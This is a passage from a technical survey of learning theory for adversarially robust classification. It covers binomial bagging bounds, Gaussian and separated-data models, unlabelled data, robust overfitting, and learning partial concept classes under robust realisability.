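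The learner still has only one training sample, so Montasser draws new samples from it with replacement and bounds the error on the examples that the resamples leave out.

### Binomial bagging and a two-step count

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof that uses only counting. Their learner, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset A of the training sample and labels each point by a majority vote of the 2ⁿ resulting classifiers h_A. This is equivalent to keeping each example with probability 1/2 and averaging over all outcomes.

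Binomial bagging can be tested on any robustly realisable sample of n examples by leaving out each example in turn, applying bagging to the rest, and checking whether the vote makes a robust mistake on the one left out. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that it does so for at most 60v of the n examples. A new example is statistically no different from one that was left out, so the expected robust error after n − 1 training examples is at most 60v/n.

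For each of the q mistakes, fix a perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels. The first step shows that many subsets produce many errors on these q points. The vote without example i uses the 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets that omit i. Since it is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of these subsets, or a quarter of all 2ⁿ, give a classifier that mislabels zᵢ. Averaged over all subsets, h_A therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q points. No classifier mislabels more than q of them, so at least 1/16 of all subsets must give a classifier that mislabels q/5 or more. If the share were smaller, the average would be below

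(1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

The second step shows that no single pattern of errors can occur too often. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns on q fixed points when q ≥ v ≥ 1. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least

2ⁿ / (16 (eq/v)^v)

subsets. But if A contains example i, then h_A is robustly correct on that example and labels zᵢ correctly. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two numbers gives

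2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/v)^v.

For q = 60v the left side is 4,096^v and the right side is about 16 · 163^v, so the inequality fails. It fails for every larger q too, because the left side grows faster. Hence q < 60v. (If v = 0, all classifiers in the class are identical and q = 0.)

The proof does not use the size of the perturbation sets. The only fact about robustness it uses is that keeping an example makes h_A correct at all of its perturbations, including the one the adversary will use.

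The bound on the expected error still allows the error to be much larger on some training samples. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1 and take a majority vote of the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of this vote is at most a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/n.

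The same count shows that some classes also have good proper learners. Suppose that for any list of classifiers in H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. The smallest such k ≥ 2 is the projection number of the class. A proper learner can output this member instead of the vote. It then errs at a point only if at least a fraction 1/k of the classifiers do, and the count gives a number of examples of order

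(kv log k + log(1/δ)) / ε.

In the class that spoils 100 of 300 balls, at most one classifier outputs −1 at any point, so the majority vote of all the classifiers is +1 everywhere. But no classifier in the class is +1 everywhere. The projection number is therefore at least the number of classifiers, which makes the bound useless for this class.

### When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, RERM may make a robust mistake even on an example it has kept, so Hanneke and Shaeiri compare kept and omitted examples. For each example i, let zᵢ now be the perturbation in U(xᵢ) mislabelled by the largest share of the classifiers trained without example i, and let pᵢ be that share. For a random subset A of the examples, let σᵢ be +1 if A omits example i and −1 if A contains it. The σᵢ are independent random signs, as in the definition of Rademacher complexity.

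The errors of h_A at the omitted points equal its errors at the kept points plus the sum of σᵢ over all points it mislabels. On the kept examples, h_A makes no more robust mistakes than the best classifier for the whole sample. Since each example is omitted half of the time, taking averages gives

(p₁ + … + pₙ)/n ≤ R̂_min + 2 Rad(F),

where R̂_min is the lowest robust training error in the class and F contains the ordinary 0–1 losses on the fixed examples (zᵢ, yᵢ). This is the natural Rademacher complexity, which is at most of order √(v/n) for any points zᵢ. The adversarial Rademacher complexity, which can be far larger, does not appear.

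A majority vote can make a robust mistake on example i whenever pᵢ is at least 1/2, so its error can be twice the average of the pᵢ. If the best robust training error is 10%, the bound would guarantee only about 20%. The learner instead computes the share of classifiers that predict +1 at each point and predicts +1 when this share reaches a threshold. If the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust mistake on example i is exactly pᵢ. Some threshold therefore has an error no higher than the average of the pᵢ. The learner chooses a threshold using training examples that it has set aside, and it needs few of them because it is choosing a single number.

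A refined version of this argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ R_min + C [ √( R_min (v + log(1/δ))/n ) + (v + log(1/δ))/n ],

where ĥ is the output, R_min is the lowest robust error in the class and C is a constant. It follows that (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough in the agnostic setting, up to a constant. Fewer suffice when R_min is small. At R_min = 1%, for instance, the square-root term is a tenth of what it would be at R_min = 100%, and at R_min = 0 only the realisable rate remains. Montasser also obtained an agnostic bound, by a general reduction to the realisable setting, but it has an extra factor of log² n next to v.

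### The computational price

Exact binomial bagging needs 2ⁿ calls to RERM, or about 10³⁰ for a sample of 100 examples. A random selection of subsets is enough if the resulting classifiers vote in nearly the same proportions as the full set at every input. The dual VC dimension, v*, determines how many classifiers this takes. Montasser showed that his version of bagging needs on the order of v* + log(1/δ) calls. These calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas boosting has to run in sequence.

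So the number of RERM calls now depends on v*, while the number of examples does not, and this dependence can be unavoidable. For every v and every sample size, Montasser constructed a family of classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1. If a learner accesses the class only through RERM and makes at most v* − 1 calls, then for some class in the family and some robustly realisable distribution, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3. In natural learning, by contrast, a vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal.

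When v = 1, for example, v* = 3, so the learner may make two calls, which return classifiers h₁ and h₂. The class is built so that only h₁ labels a certain point −1, and only h₂ labels a second point +1. Therefore h₁ labels both points −1 and h₂ labels both +1, and neither distinguishes them. The correct classifier, which is very unlikely to be h₁ or h₂, labels the first point +1 and the second −1. The construction shuffles many copies of the two points, most of which do not occur in the training sample, so the learner can only guess which point is which, and the adversary exploits its wrong guesses.

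This lower bound applies to specially built classes. For linear classifiers, v* is about equal to v, and for feedforward networks with threshold units it is at most polynomial in v. Adversarially training that many networks to take a vote would still require a lot of compute.

The theorems also do not contradict the wide robust gaps of trained networks, because those gaps come from single networks trained by a method that only approximates RERM. In addition, with 50,000 training images, 60v/n is below 1 only if v is below about 833, and the VC dimension of a modern image classifier is far larger. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether voting among adversarially trained networks reduces robust overfitting, but their theorem does not predict how large any reduction would be.

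### Finite perturbation sets and tolerance

The new bound improves two earlier results that restricted the problem to make robust learning easier. One is the RERM bound of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, which allows at most k perturbations per input and requires about v log(k)/ε examples in the realisable setting, up to further logarithms. If the adversary can raise, lower or keep each of 784 pixels, with a fixed step size, then k = 3⁷⁸⁴ and log k is about 861. Montasser's bound of order v/ε has no log(k) factor, so it applies even when k is infinite.

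The improvement requires an improper learner. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019 that their impossibility proof implies the number of examples a proper learner needs sometimes includes a factor of log k, however small v is. The proof spoils a ball in a different place for each classifier, which requires many points per ball, so the number of perturbations limits how many examples it can force a proper learner to need.

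Learning with tolerance relaxes the target instead. The learner has to withstand attacks of radius r, but its error is compared with the best robust error in the class at a slightly larger radius, (1 + τ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues proposed a simple learner that runs RERM once at the larger radius and then smooths the result by giving each point the majority label within distance τr. In the realisable setting, this needs on the order of v·d·log(1 + 1/τ)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the dimension d because the proof replaces each ball with a finite set of points and applies the v log k bound. For 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, the factor d·log(1 + 1/τ) is about 1,900.

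Bagging removes this factor and needs no tolerance. The theorem for radius r also covers the tolerant problem, because a classifier that withstands the larger radius also withstands the smaller one. The smoothing learner still has the advantage of calling RERM only once, and its output is close to a member of the class. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that proper learning can fail for a class of VC dimension 1 even with tolerance, so some improperness is unavoidable.

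### A fixed class and a fixed adversary

The 2026 bounds hold with the same constants for every choice of perturbation sets. One choice is U(x) = {x}, which makes robust learning the same as natural learning. The classical lower bounds then apply, so a bound that depends only on v and holds for all adversaries can be smaller than the natural one by at most a constant factor.

For a fixed class and a fixed adversary, the robust learner never needs more examples than the natural learner's worst case, apart from that constant, and it may need far fewer. Montasser and colleagues consider linear classifiers with infinitely many input features, where the adversary can overwrite all but 50 of them. The VC dimension is infinite, so natural learning is impossible in the worst case. Robust learning needs only on the order of 50/ε examples in the realisable setting, up to logarithmic factors, because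 the learner can ignore every feature that the adversary controls. The guarantee is again relative to the best robust error in the class. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need many more examples than natural learning.

For some adversaries, bagging needs more examples than the best robust learner. It uses the perturbation sets of the training examples but not those of other inputs. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local and construct a problem on which they all fail. The problem has infinitely many pairs of points, each with an upper point labelled +1, a lower point labelled −1 and a middle point between them. In each pair, the adversary can move either the upper or the lower point to the middle, but not both. Every classifier in the class labels the upper and lower points correctly, and the class contains every labelling of the middle points.

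A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can work out the right label for each middle point without any data, but a local learner has to guess that label for each pair it has not seen. If the data come from 3m pairs and it sees m examples, at least two thirds of the pairs are unseen. It guesses wrong on half of these on average, and each wrong guess makes one of the two points in the pair vulnerable, so its average robust error is at least 1/6. The VC dimension is infinite here, so the bagging theorems give no guarantee.

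For a fixed class and adversary, the dimension G measures how many examples the best learner needs, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that a simpler quantity also measures this. It is the largest n for which the graph has a finite part where every collection has an edge for each of its n examples. For U(x) = {x}, this quantity equals the VC dimension. In the earlier example of attacks within 10 blocks of 100 points, it is 10, while the VC dimension is 1,000. It cannot exceed 10 because any 11 examples include two from the same block. These two must have the same label, so neither can be exchanged for an example with the opposite label while the other stays. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as open.

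## Data distributions on which robustness needs more examples

A worst-case theorem covers all distributions, so it can hide large differences between natural and robust learning on particular ones. On some distributions, natural learning needs far fewer examples than in the worst case, while robust learning does not. The standard example is two overlapping clouds of points, studied by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).

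### Two Gaussian clouds

In this model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + noise. The vector θ is fixed but unknown and has Euclidean length √d, as it would if each of its d entries were +1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, where σ is a constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, a single coordinate is therefore almost pure noise, and predicting the label reliably requires combining many coordinates.

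The learner averages the n vectors yᵢxᵢ to get w and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Each yᵢxᵢ equals θ plus noise, so w equals θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n per coordinate. With one training example, w is mostly noise and has length about σ√d. The margin on a new example has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of about σ²√d, so the mean is about √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. If σ = 0.6d^(1/4), this ratio is about 2.8 for every d, so one labelled example is enough for a natural error of about 0.3%.

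An ℓ∞ attack of radius r subtracts r‖w‖₁ from the margin. If the learner knew θ, whose ℓ1 norm is d, an attack with r = 1/4 would remove only a quarter of the mean margin, so a highly robust classifier exists. But the noisy weights learned from one example are typically 0.8σ in size, so the attack removes 0.8rσ times the mean margin. σ grows with d, so for any fixed r the attack eventually succeeds on almost every input. The noise in the weights mostly cancels in natural predictions, but the adversary can exploit every noisy weight. Averaging n examples divides this noise by √n, so the learner needs on the order of r²σ², or r²√d, examples to withstand the attack.

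### Why a better learner does not help much

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner, linear or not, needs nearly this many examples. They draw θ from a standard normal distribution. Given the training sample, the best guess for θ is m, a shrunken version of the average w. Given only the sample, new positive examples follow a normal distribution centred at m, and new negative ones follow the same distribution centred at −m.

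If no entry of m exceeds r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and no classifier can do better than random guessing. When n is much smaller than σ², the largest entry of m is about √(2n log d)/σ, so the attack works until n reaches the order of r²√d/log d.

Majority votes helped in the worst-case theorems because different classifiers were vulnerable at different points. Here the perturbation depends on the training sample but not on the classifier, so the same perturbation defeats any majority vote.

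Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give explicit constants in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They set σ² = √(dn₀), so that n₀ labelled examples bring the natural error of the averaging classifier to at most 1/3. The classifier's robust error is at most 0.1% with 4r²√(dn₀) examples, provided d is large enough. With r²√(dn₀)/(8 log d) examples or fewer, every learner has a robust error of about 50%.

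For d = 10⁹, n₀ = 10 and r = 0.4, natural learning takes 10 examples, while robust learning takes between 96 and 64,000. If every entry of θ is +1 or −1, a direct calculation shows that the robust error of the averaging classifier drops from nearly 100% to nearly 0 at around 11,000 examples. With the same n₀ and r but the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, 3,072, the lower bound is less than one example. The theorem shows how the requirement grows with d, but it does not by itself explain why robust learning is difficult on small images.

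### Coordinates with only two values

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is a constant times d^(−1/4). For example, if d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, each coordinate agrees 58% of the time. The classifier built from one example then has a mean margin of 256 with a standard deviation of about 100, so its natural error is about 0.5%. An ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.1 subtracts 1,000 from every margin and almost always succeeds.

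Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learner restricted to linear classifiers does need more examples for robustness, on the order of r²d/log d. Linear classifiers can only withstand attacks of radius up to about 3τ here, and at that radius the number needed is again about √d.

One example is again enough for a slightly non-linear classifier that first replaces every coordinate with its sign. An attack with r < 1 cannot change any sign, so this step undoes the attack, and the robust error equals the natural error of 0.5%. The extra examples were needed only because the classifier had to be linear, whereas in the Gaussian model every learner needs them.

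Pixels in MNIST images are mostly close to black or white, so the second model suggests that rounding should help there. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to a network and found that the network then needed far fewer MNIST images to reach a given robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

### Classes with a gap between them

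The Gaussian clouds overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) avoids this by assuming that some linear classifier has robust error zero. Let ρ be the diameter of the data divided by the margin, both in Euclidean length. A classical result is that the linear classifier with the largest margin on the training sample has an expected natural error of order ρ²/n, with no dependence on d.

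The number of examples needed for robust learning does depend on d. For any ρ > 20, any learner and any sample size n, Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. The result holds for every ℓₛ attack with s > 1, including ℓ∞.

The difficulty arises when the classes are so close together that only one boundary stays at least r away from every example. Tilting that boundary slightly may cause no natural mistakes, but it leaves some of the closest examples less than r away, where they can be attacked. To determine the boundary in all directions, the learner needs a number of these close examples that grows with d, and they may be rare in the distribution.

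If a margin still separates the classes after the attack, the dependence on d disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use an adversarial version of the perceptron, which goes through the training examples once, finds the worst perturbation of each, and adjusts the weights if the current classifier mislabels the perturbed input. Its expected robust error is of order ρᵣ²/n, where ρᵣ is the diameter of the data, including all perturbations, divided by the remaining margin.

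Suppose the data have diameter 2 and the adversary can move inputs by 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. With a margin of 0.2, ρ² is 100 and ρᵣ² is 484, so the robust bound is about five times the natural one. With a margin of 0.11, ρ² rises only to 331, but ρᵣ² rises to 48,400. At that margin, a general bound of order d/n gives a better guarantee than the robust bound for 3,072-dimensional inputs.

### An exponential requirement

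*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a more extreme example. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an unknown function φ of them. The last coordinate is δ times the label, for some small δ. A classifier that outputs the sign of the last coordinate has zero natural error, and about a dozen examples are typically enough to identify that coordinate.

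An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of at least δ can set the last coordinate to zero. The learner then has to predict φ from the other coordinates. A robust classifier exists, since rounding those coordinates to their signs and applying φ withstands any perturbation shorter than 1. But φ can be any function at all, so its values on the training inputs reveal nothing about its values elsewhere. On average over φ, every learner has a robust error of at least

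1/2 − n/2^d.

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 dimensions are enough to keep robust accuracy below 51%.

The example is extreme because φ has no structure, unlike the labels of natural images. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for a milder version of the effect in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. Much of the information that standard networks can use is therefore in directions that a small perturbation can overwrite.

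They also trained networks on a version with only components 1 to 16 and 513 onwards. Natural test accuracy was 86%, but robust test accuracy was 35%. This supports the analogy with the last coordinate of their example, although it does not show that learning CIFAR-10 robustly takes exponentially many images. In their experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of provable robust accuracy.

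### Why the worst-case theorem still holds

By the 2026 bagging theorems, robustness increases the worst-case sample size by at most a constant factor. The table compares the examples with the VC dimension v of a class that contains the robust classifiers. In the row for separated data, ε is the target error.

| Data | Natural learning | Robust learning | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds | 1 | about r²√d, up to a logarithm | d |
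| Two-valued coordinates, linear classifiers | 1 | about r²d, up to a logarithm | d |
| Two-valued coordinates, with rounding | 1 | 1 | d |
| Separated data | order ρ²/ε | order d/ε | d + 1 |
| Unknown function φ | about 12 | order 2^d | 2^(d−1) |

None of the robust requirements exceeds the theorems' upper bound, which is of order v/ε. The ratios are large because natural learning needs far fewer than v examples on these distributions. In the Gaussian model, many faint coordinates add up to a clear signal. On separated data the margin is wide, and in the last example one faint coordinate reveals the label. The adversary removes these advantages. For the class in the last row, natural learning also needs on the order of 2^d examples if the last coordinate is always zero.

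Bhattacharjee and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that, for linear classifiers, the standard VC argument produces a hard-to-learn distribution but cannot guarantee that the distribution has a wide margin. Their own construction is hard for robust learning but easy for natural learning.

Robust error is never below natural error, so robustness cannot reduce the number of examples needed if both learners face the same distributions and have to reach the same error ε. The robust learner needed fewer examples in the earlier cases because it faced fewer distributions or was compared with a best classifier that had higher error.

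### Unlabelled examples in place of labels

In the Gaussian model, most of the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues use self-training. The learner first builds the averaging classifier from n₀ labelled examples and uses it to label a large unlabelled set. It then averages the newly labelled examples to get the final weights.

Some of the new labels are wrong, but they mainly shorten the average and hardly change its direction. If 16% are wrong, for example, the signal in the average is about 0.68θ, because each wrong label cancels a right one. The length of w doesn't affect predictions, and the noise still shrinks as the unlabelled set grows. Carmon and colleagues proved that 288r²√(dn₀) unlabelled examples bring the robust error down to 0.1%. In the earlier numerical case, 10 labelled and 4.6 million unlabelled examples replace 64,000 labelled ones.

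*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a learner that needs only one labelled example. The learner finds the direction along which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to θ or −θ, and uses the labelled example to choose between the two. It needs on the order of d unlabelled examples, more than the √d that self-training needs.

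Zhai and colleagues also give a general reason why unlabelled data should help. A robust mistake requires either a natural mistake or a change of label within U(x), so

R(h) ≤ N(h) + P[ h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ].

The last term does not involve the true label, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled examples. But the learner must still estimate it from a finite sample for every classifier it might choose, and the class of these instability events can be as complex as the class of robust losses. The inequality therefore shows which examples need labels, but it does not show that the total number of examples needed is small.

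Unlabelled data also improves robustness on real images. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set, robust test accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5% against the strongest attack they tried, and natural accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they found that removing the labels from 531,000 extra training images lowered robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

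The theorem requires new inputs. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result with on the order of √d unlabelled examples, but note that comparisons of adversarial training methods usually forbid extra data. Researchers then use altered copies of the training images instead. These may help in practice, but the theorem does not cover them because they are not independent draws from the distribution.

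### When more data widens the difference between models

More data can also make robust training hurt natural performance more. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare the natural test loss of a robustly trained model with that of a standard one. The gap in the title is this difference, not test error minus training error. Their loss is minus the margin, and each weight lies between −W and W.

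With this loss, training treats each coordinate separately. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ in one coordinate. The standard model gives the coordinate weight W or −W, depending on the sign of u. The robust model does the same if |u| > r but otherwise gives it weight zero, because the adversary could more than cancel its contribution.

Suppose the true mean of the coordinate is μ > 0 and the attack strength r is greater than μ. With few examples, noise often pushes |u| above r, and the robust model uses the coordinate anyway. As n grows, u settles near μ and the robust model drops the coordinate, while the standard model uses it more reliably. The difference in natural loss therefore grows towards a positive limit, because getting better at the robust task means ignoring a coordinate that helps natural accuracy.

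If r < μ, the difference first grows and then shrinks to zero as examples are added. When the noise has standard deviation 2μ, the difference keeps growing up to at least 6 examples for r = 0.5μ and at least 24 for r = 0.95μ. Min, Chen and Karbasi (*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, 2020) extended the analysis to the robust model's own test loss, which can also increase with more data.

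Chen and colleagues found one case in which robust training improves natural performance. They fit a line through the origin to a single example whose input x is normally distributed. The standard estimate of the slope is y/x, which has infinite expected squared error because x can be very close to zero. The robust estimate is zero whenever |x| < r, so its expected error is finite. With more examples, the standard estimate is better. Robust training helps here by stabilising the estimate, and an ordinary penalty on large slopes would have a similar effect.

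On image benchmarks, the gap in natural accuracy between robust and standard models is still large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models, published up to 2024, with standard models. Of the 98 trained for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the most robust has a natural accuracy of 93.6%, while the best standard model reaches 99.5%. Part of the gap comes from architecture. The 98 models average 12.0 percentage points below the best standard model, but only 7.6 below a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The gap has narrowed over the years, and Carmon and colleagues' extra images also raised natural accuracy, so the widening that Chen and colleagues proved for simple models has not been the main trend.

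### Robust gaps in trained networks

Yin and colleagues cited a CIFAR-10 network with a 49-point gap between robust training and test accuracy. Its robust test accuracy of 47% was the best published in 2018. Its natural test accuracy was about 87%, so most of its failure to generalise was in robustness. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found only a small robust gap, with robust accuracy of about 90%.

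Recent gaps are much smaller. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo and colleagues (2026) discourage a network from relying on image backgrounds. They report a robust gap of 2.86 percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.51 for the previous method. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images reduces their CIFAR-10 gap to 1.95 points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they report a gap of 8.72 points.

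These networks are much less robust than their small gaps might suggest. The CIFAR-10 network with the gap of 2.86 points has a robust test accuracy of 54.6% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. That is about 8 points above the 2018 figure, although AutoAttack is a harder test. The gap shrank by about 46 points, so much of the shrinkage probably comes from lower robust accuracy on the training set. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, the highest robust accuracy against AutoAttack is 75.3%.

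*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares attack radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that robust overfitting is mild at 2/255 and worse at larger radii. A larger radius leaves more training images that a network can fit only by memorising.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identified such images directly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random starts each, and stopped each network at its best robust test accuracy. All 60 copies of a small network failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. All 60 copies of a much larger network failed on the same 1,559. Larger networks can learn most of the images that small ones fail on, so these images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted.

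### Harmless and harmful overfitting

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly, even under attack, and still generalise well. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Earlier work proved that it can occur in adversarial training for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to a simplified transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and learns how much attention to give each one.

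In their model, one patch carries a signal vector μ that determines the label, and the others contain normal noise perpendicular to the signal. The input dimension must be much larger than the square of the number of examples, and the signal must be strong enough relative to the noise. Adversarial training then brings the robust training loss close to zero, and for an ℓ2 attack of radius r on each patch,

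R(f) ≤ exp( −C (‖μ‖₂ − r)²/σ² ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and C is a constant. Setting r = 0 gives the bound on natural error. An attack half as long as the signal reduces the exponent to a quarter, so a natural bound of one in a billion becomes a robust bound of about 0.6%. Both errors are tiny, but the robust bound is still the larger one.

Lee and Chung analyse a similar model and reach the opposite outcome by assuming that a few training examples carry a signal the network cannot represent. A second, robust network acts as a teacher, and the first learns to match its predictions. If the teacher is confident about the unlearnable examples, the network can match it only by memorising their noise, which eventually overwhelms the signal it has learned. This can happen even if the number of such examples grows only like log d. If the teacher is uncertain about them,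 the network can match it without memorising the noise and stays robust.

Whether overfitting is benign in these models therefore depends on whether every training example contains a signal that the network can learn. CIFAR-10 seems closer to Lee and Chung's assumption, since there are thousands of images that all 60 small networks failed on. Both models are far simpler than real data, however. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the formal results rely on simple synthetic distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

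## Learning natural accuracy from fewer labels when a robust classifier exists

Robustness can also be an assumption about the data instead of a goal. Suppose we only want low natural error, but we know that the data are robustly realisable, meaning that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. This assumption rules out many distributions that we would otherwise have to allow for, so fewer labelled examples may be enough.

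Attias and colleagues proved that some learner then reaches natural error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of labelled examples of order

(VC_U · log²(VC_U/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

In the worst case, every learner needs at least on the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples. VC_U is the largest number of whole perturbation sets that the class can label in every way. It is at most v and can be finite even when v is infinite.

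For example, take 1,000 inputs and one more point z. The adversary can leave an input alone or move it to z, and the class contains every labelling of the 1,001 points. Since v = 1,001, a learner that doesn't assume a robust classifier exists has to see the labels of most inputs. Every perturbation set contains z, so a classifier can't give two of them different constant labels, and VC_U = 1. If the data are robustly realisable, all examples have the same label, and one labelled example is enough.

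Robust training alone does not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every label is +1 and the training set contains half of the inputs. RERM may then choose the classifier that labels those inputs and z as +1 and everything else as −1, which has robust training error 0 but natural error 50%.

### Classifiers as partial functions

Attias and colleagues start from the same three-valued functions as Cullina and colleagues, but treat ⊥ as undefined. Each classifier h becomes a partial function h*, which is undefined at any x where h assigns both labels within U(x). If h has robust error zero, h* is defined and correct on all the data. Finding a classifier with low natural error is therefore the same as learning a partial function that fits the data perfectly.

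*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) credits Long with introducing this kind of learning problem. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues developed the general theory in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (2021). They define the VC dimension of a class of partial functions as the size of the largest set on which the functions produce every pattern of +1 and −1. An undefined value does not count towards a pattern. For the functions h*, this dimension equals VC_U.

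Alon and colleagues proved that a class of partial functions is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, as with ordinary classes. The usual proof does not work for partial functions, because one can fit the whole training sample and be undefined on every other input, so low training error is little evidence of low error on new data. Their proof instead uses the one-inclusion graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which Montasser and colleagues later adapted to robust learning.

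The algorithm takes the n − 1 training inputs and the new input whose label it has to predict. It lists every labelling of these n inputs that is produced by some function in the class defined on all of them. It joins two labellings with an edge if they differ at exactly one input, and gives every edge a direction in advance. If the training labels leave two labellings possible, these differ only at the new input, and the algorithm chooses the one that their edge points to.

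For a class of VC dimension k, the edges can be directed so that at most k of them point away from any labelling. Suppose each of the n inputs is treated in turn as the new one. The algorithm errs only when the edge points away from the true labelling, so it errs at most k times. The new input is statistically no different from the others, so the expected natural error is at most k/n. Here k is VC_U, so the bound is VC_U/n. With VC_U = 100, about 10,000 labelled examples guarantee an expected error of at most 1%.

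Attias and colleagues get their high-probability bound by boosting this algorithm, and the boosting produces the squared logarithm. Replacing boosting with the vote over prefixes of the sample that Hanneke and Shaeiri use for bagging removes the squared logarithm, because the vote needs only a leave-one-out guarantee. The number of labels then matches the lower bound up to a constant.

Listing all the labellings is impractical for most classes. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) gives a learner for partial functions that needs only yes-or-no answers about whether some function in the class fits a given data set. Here, that means whether some classifier is robustly correct on all the given examples. The learner makes polynomially many such queries, but its sample size grows like the cube of the VC dimension. For VC_U = 100, this factor is a million, compared with a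 hundred under linear growth, ignoring the dependence on ε.

### Why the learner must be improper

A small change to the example with the shared point z makes every proper learner fail. There are 300 inputs. For each set of 200 inputs, the class contains the classifier that labels those inputs and z +1 and the other 100 inputs −1. No classifier labels a whole perturbation set −1, so VC_U = 0. The data are uniform over 200 randomly chosen inputs, all labelled +1, so one classifier in the class has robust error 0.

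A proper learner has to output a classifier that labels 100 inputs −1. By the same calculation as for the spoiled balls, its average natural error after 100 examples is at least 25%, so it fails even without an attack. An improper learner can answer +1 everywhere and make no mistakes. Attias and colleagues use this idea to build a class on which the natural error of any proper learner exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

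Adding one constant classifier to the class would fix the problem in this example, but Alon and colleagues proved that no such repair works in general. They describe a class of partial functions that has VC dimension 1 and is learnable from on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples, yet the set of classifiers that any successful learner may output has infinite VC dimension. ERM over a fixed class of ordinary classifiers therefore cannot be a general method here, whichever class we choose.

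This result also applies to robustly realisable data. To show this, we give every input x a twin x′ and allow the adversary to swap the two. We then represent each partial function by an ordinary classifier that gives both twins the function's value where it is defined and gives them opposite labels where it is undefined. Converting this classifier into h* recovers the original partial function. So there is a class with VC_U = 1 for which the learner needs very few labels but has to choose from an extremely rich set of classifiers.

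### Margins as robust realisability

The best-known case of this theorem is the classical margin bound for linear classifiers, which is older than research on adversarial examples. In this case, the classifiers have no offset, the inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, and the attacks are ℓ2 with radius r. The data are robustly realisable when some linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin greater than r. As shown earlier, VC_U is at most 1/r² here, so the theorem gives a bound that does not depend on the dimension d.

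Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron already has such a guarantee. It goes through the examples and adds yx to its weights w whenever it mislabels x. Let w₀ be the separating direction, with length 1. Each correction increases ⟨w, w₀⟩ by at least r and the squared length of w by at most 1. After M corrections, Mr is therefore at most √M, so M is at most 1/r². The same inequality gave the bound on VC_U.

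The table compares how many labelled examples are enough to reduce the expected natural error to 1% for inputs with 3,072 coordinates. Both columns use the one-inclusion bound, which is the VC dimension divided by n.

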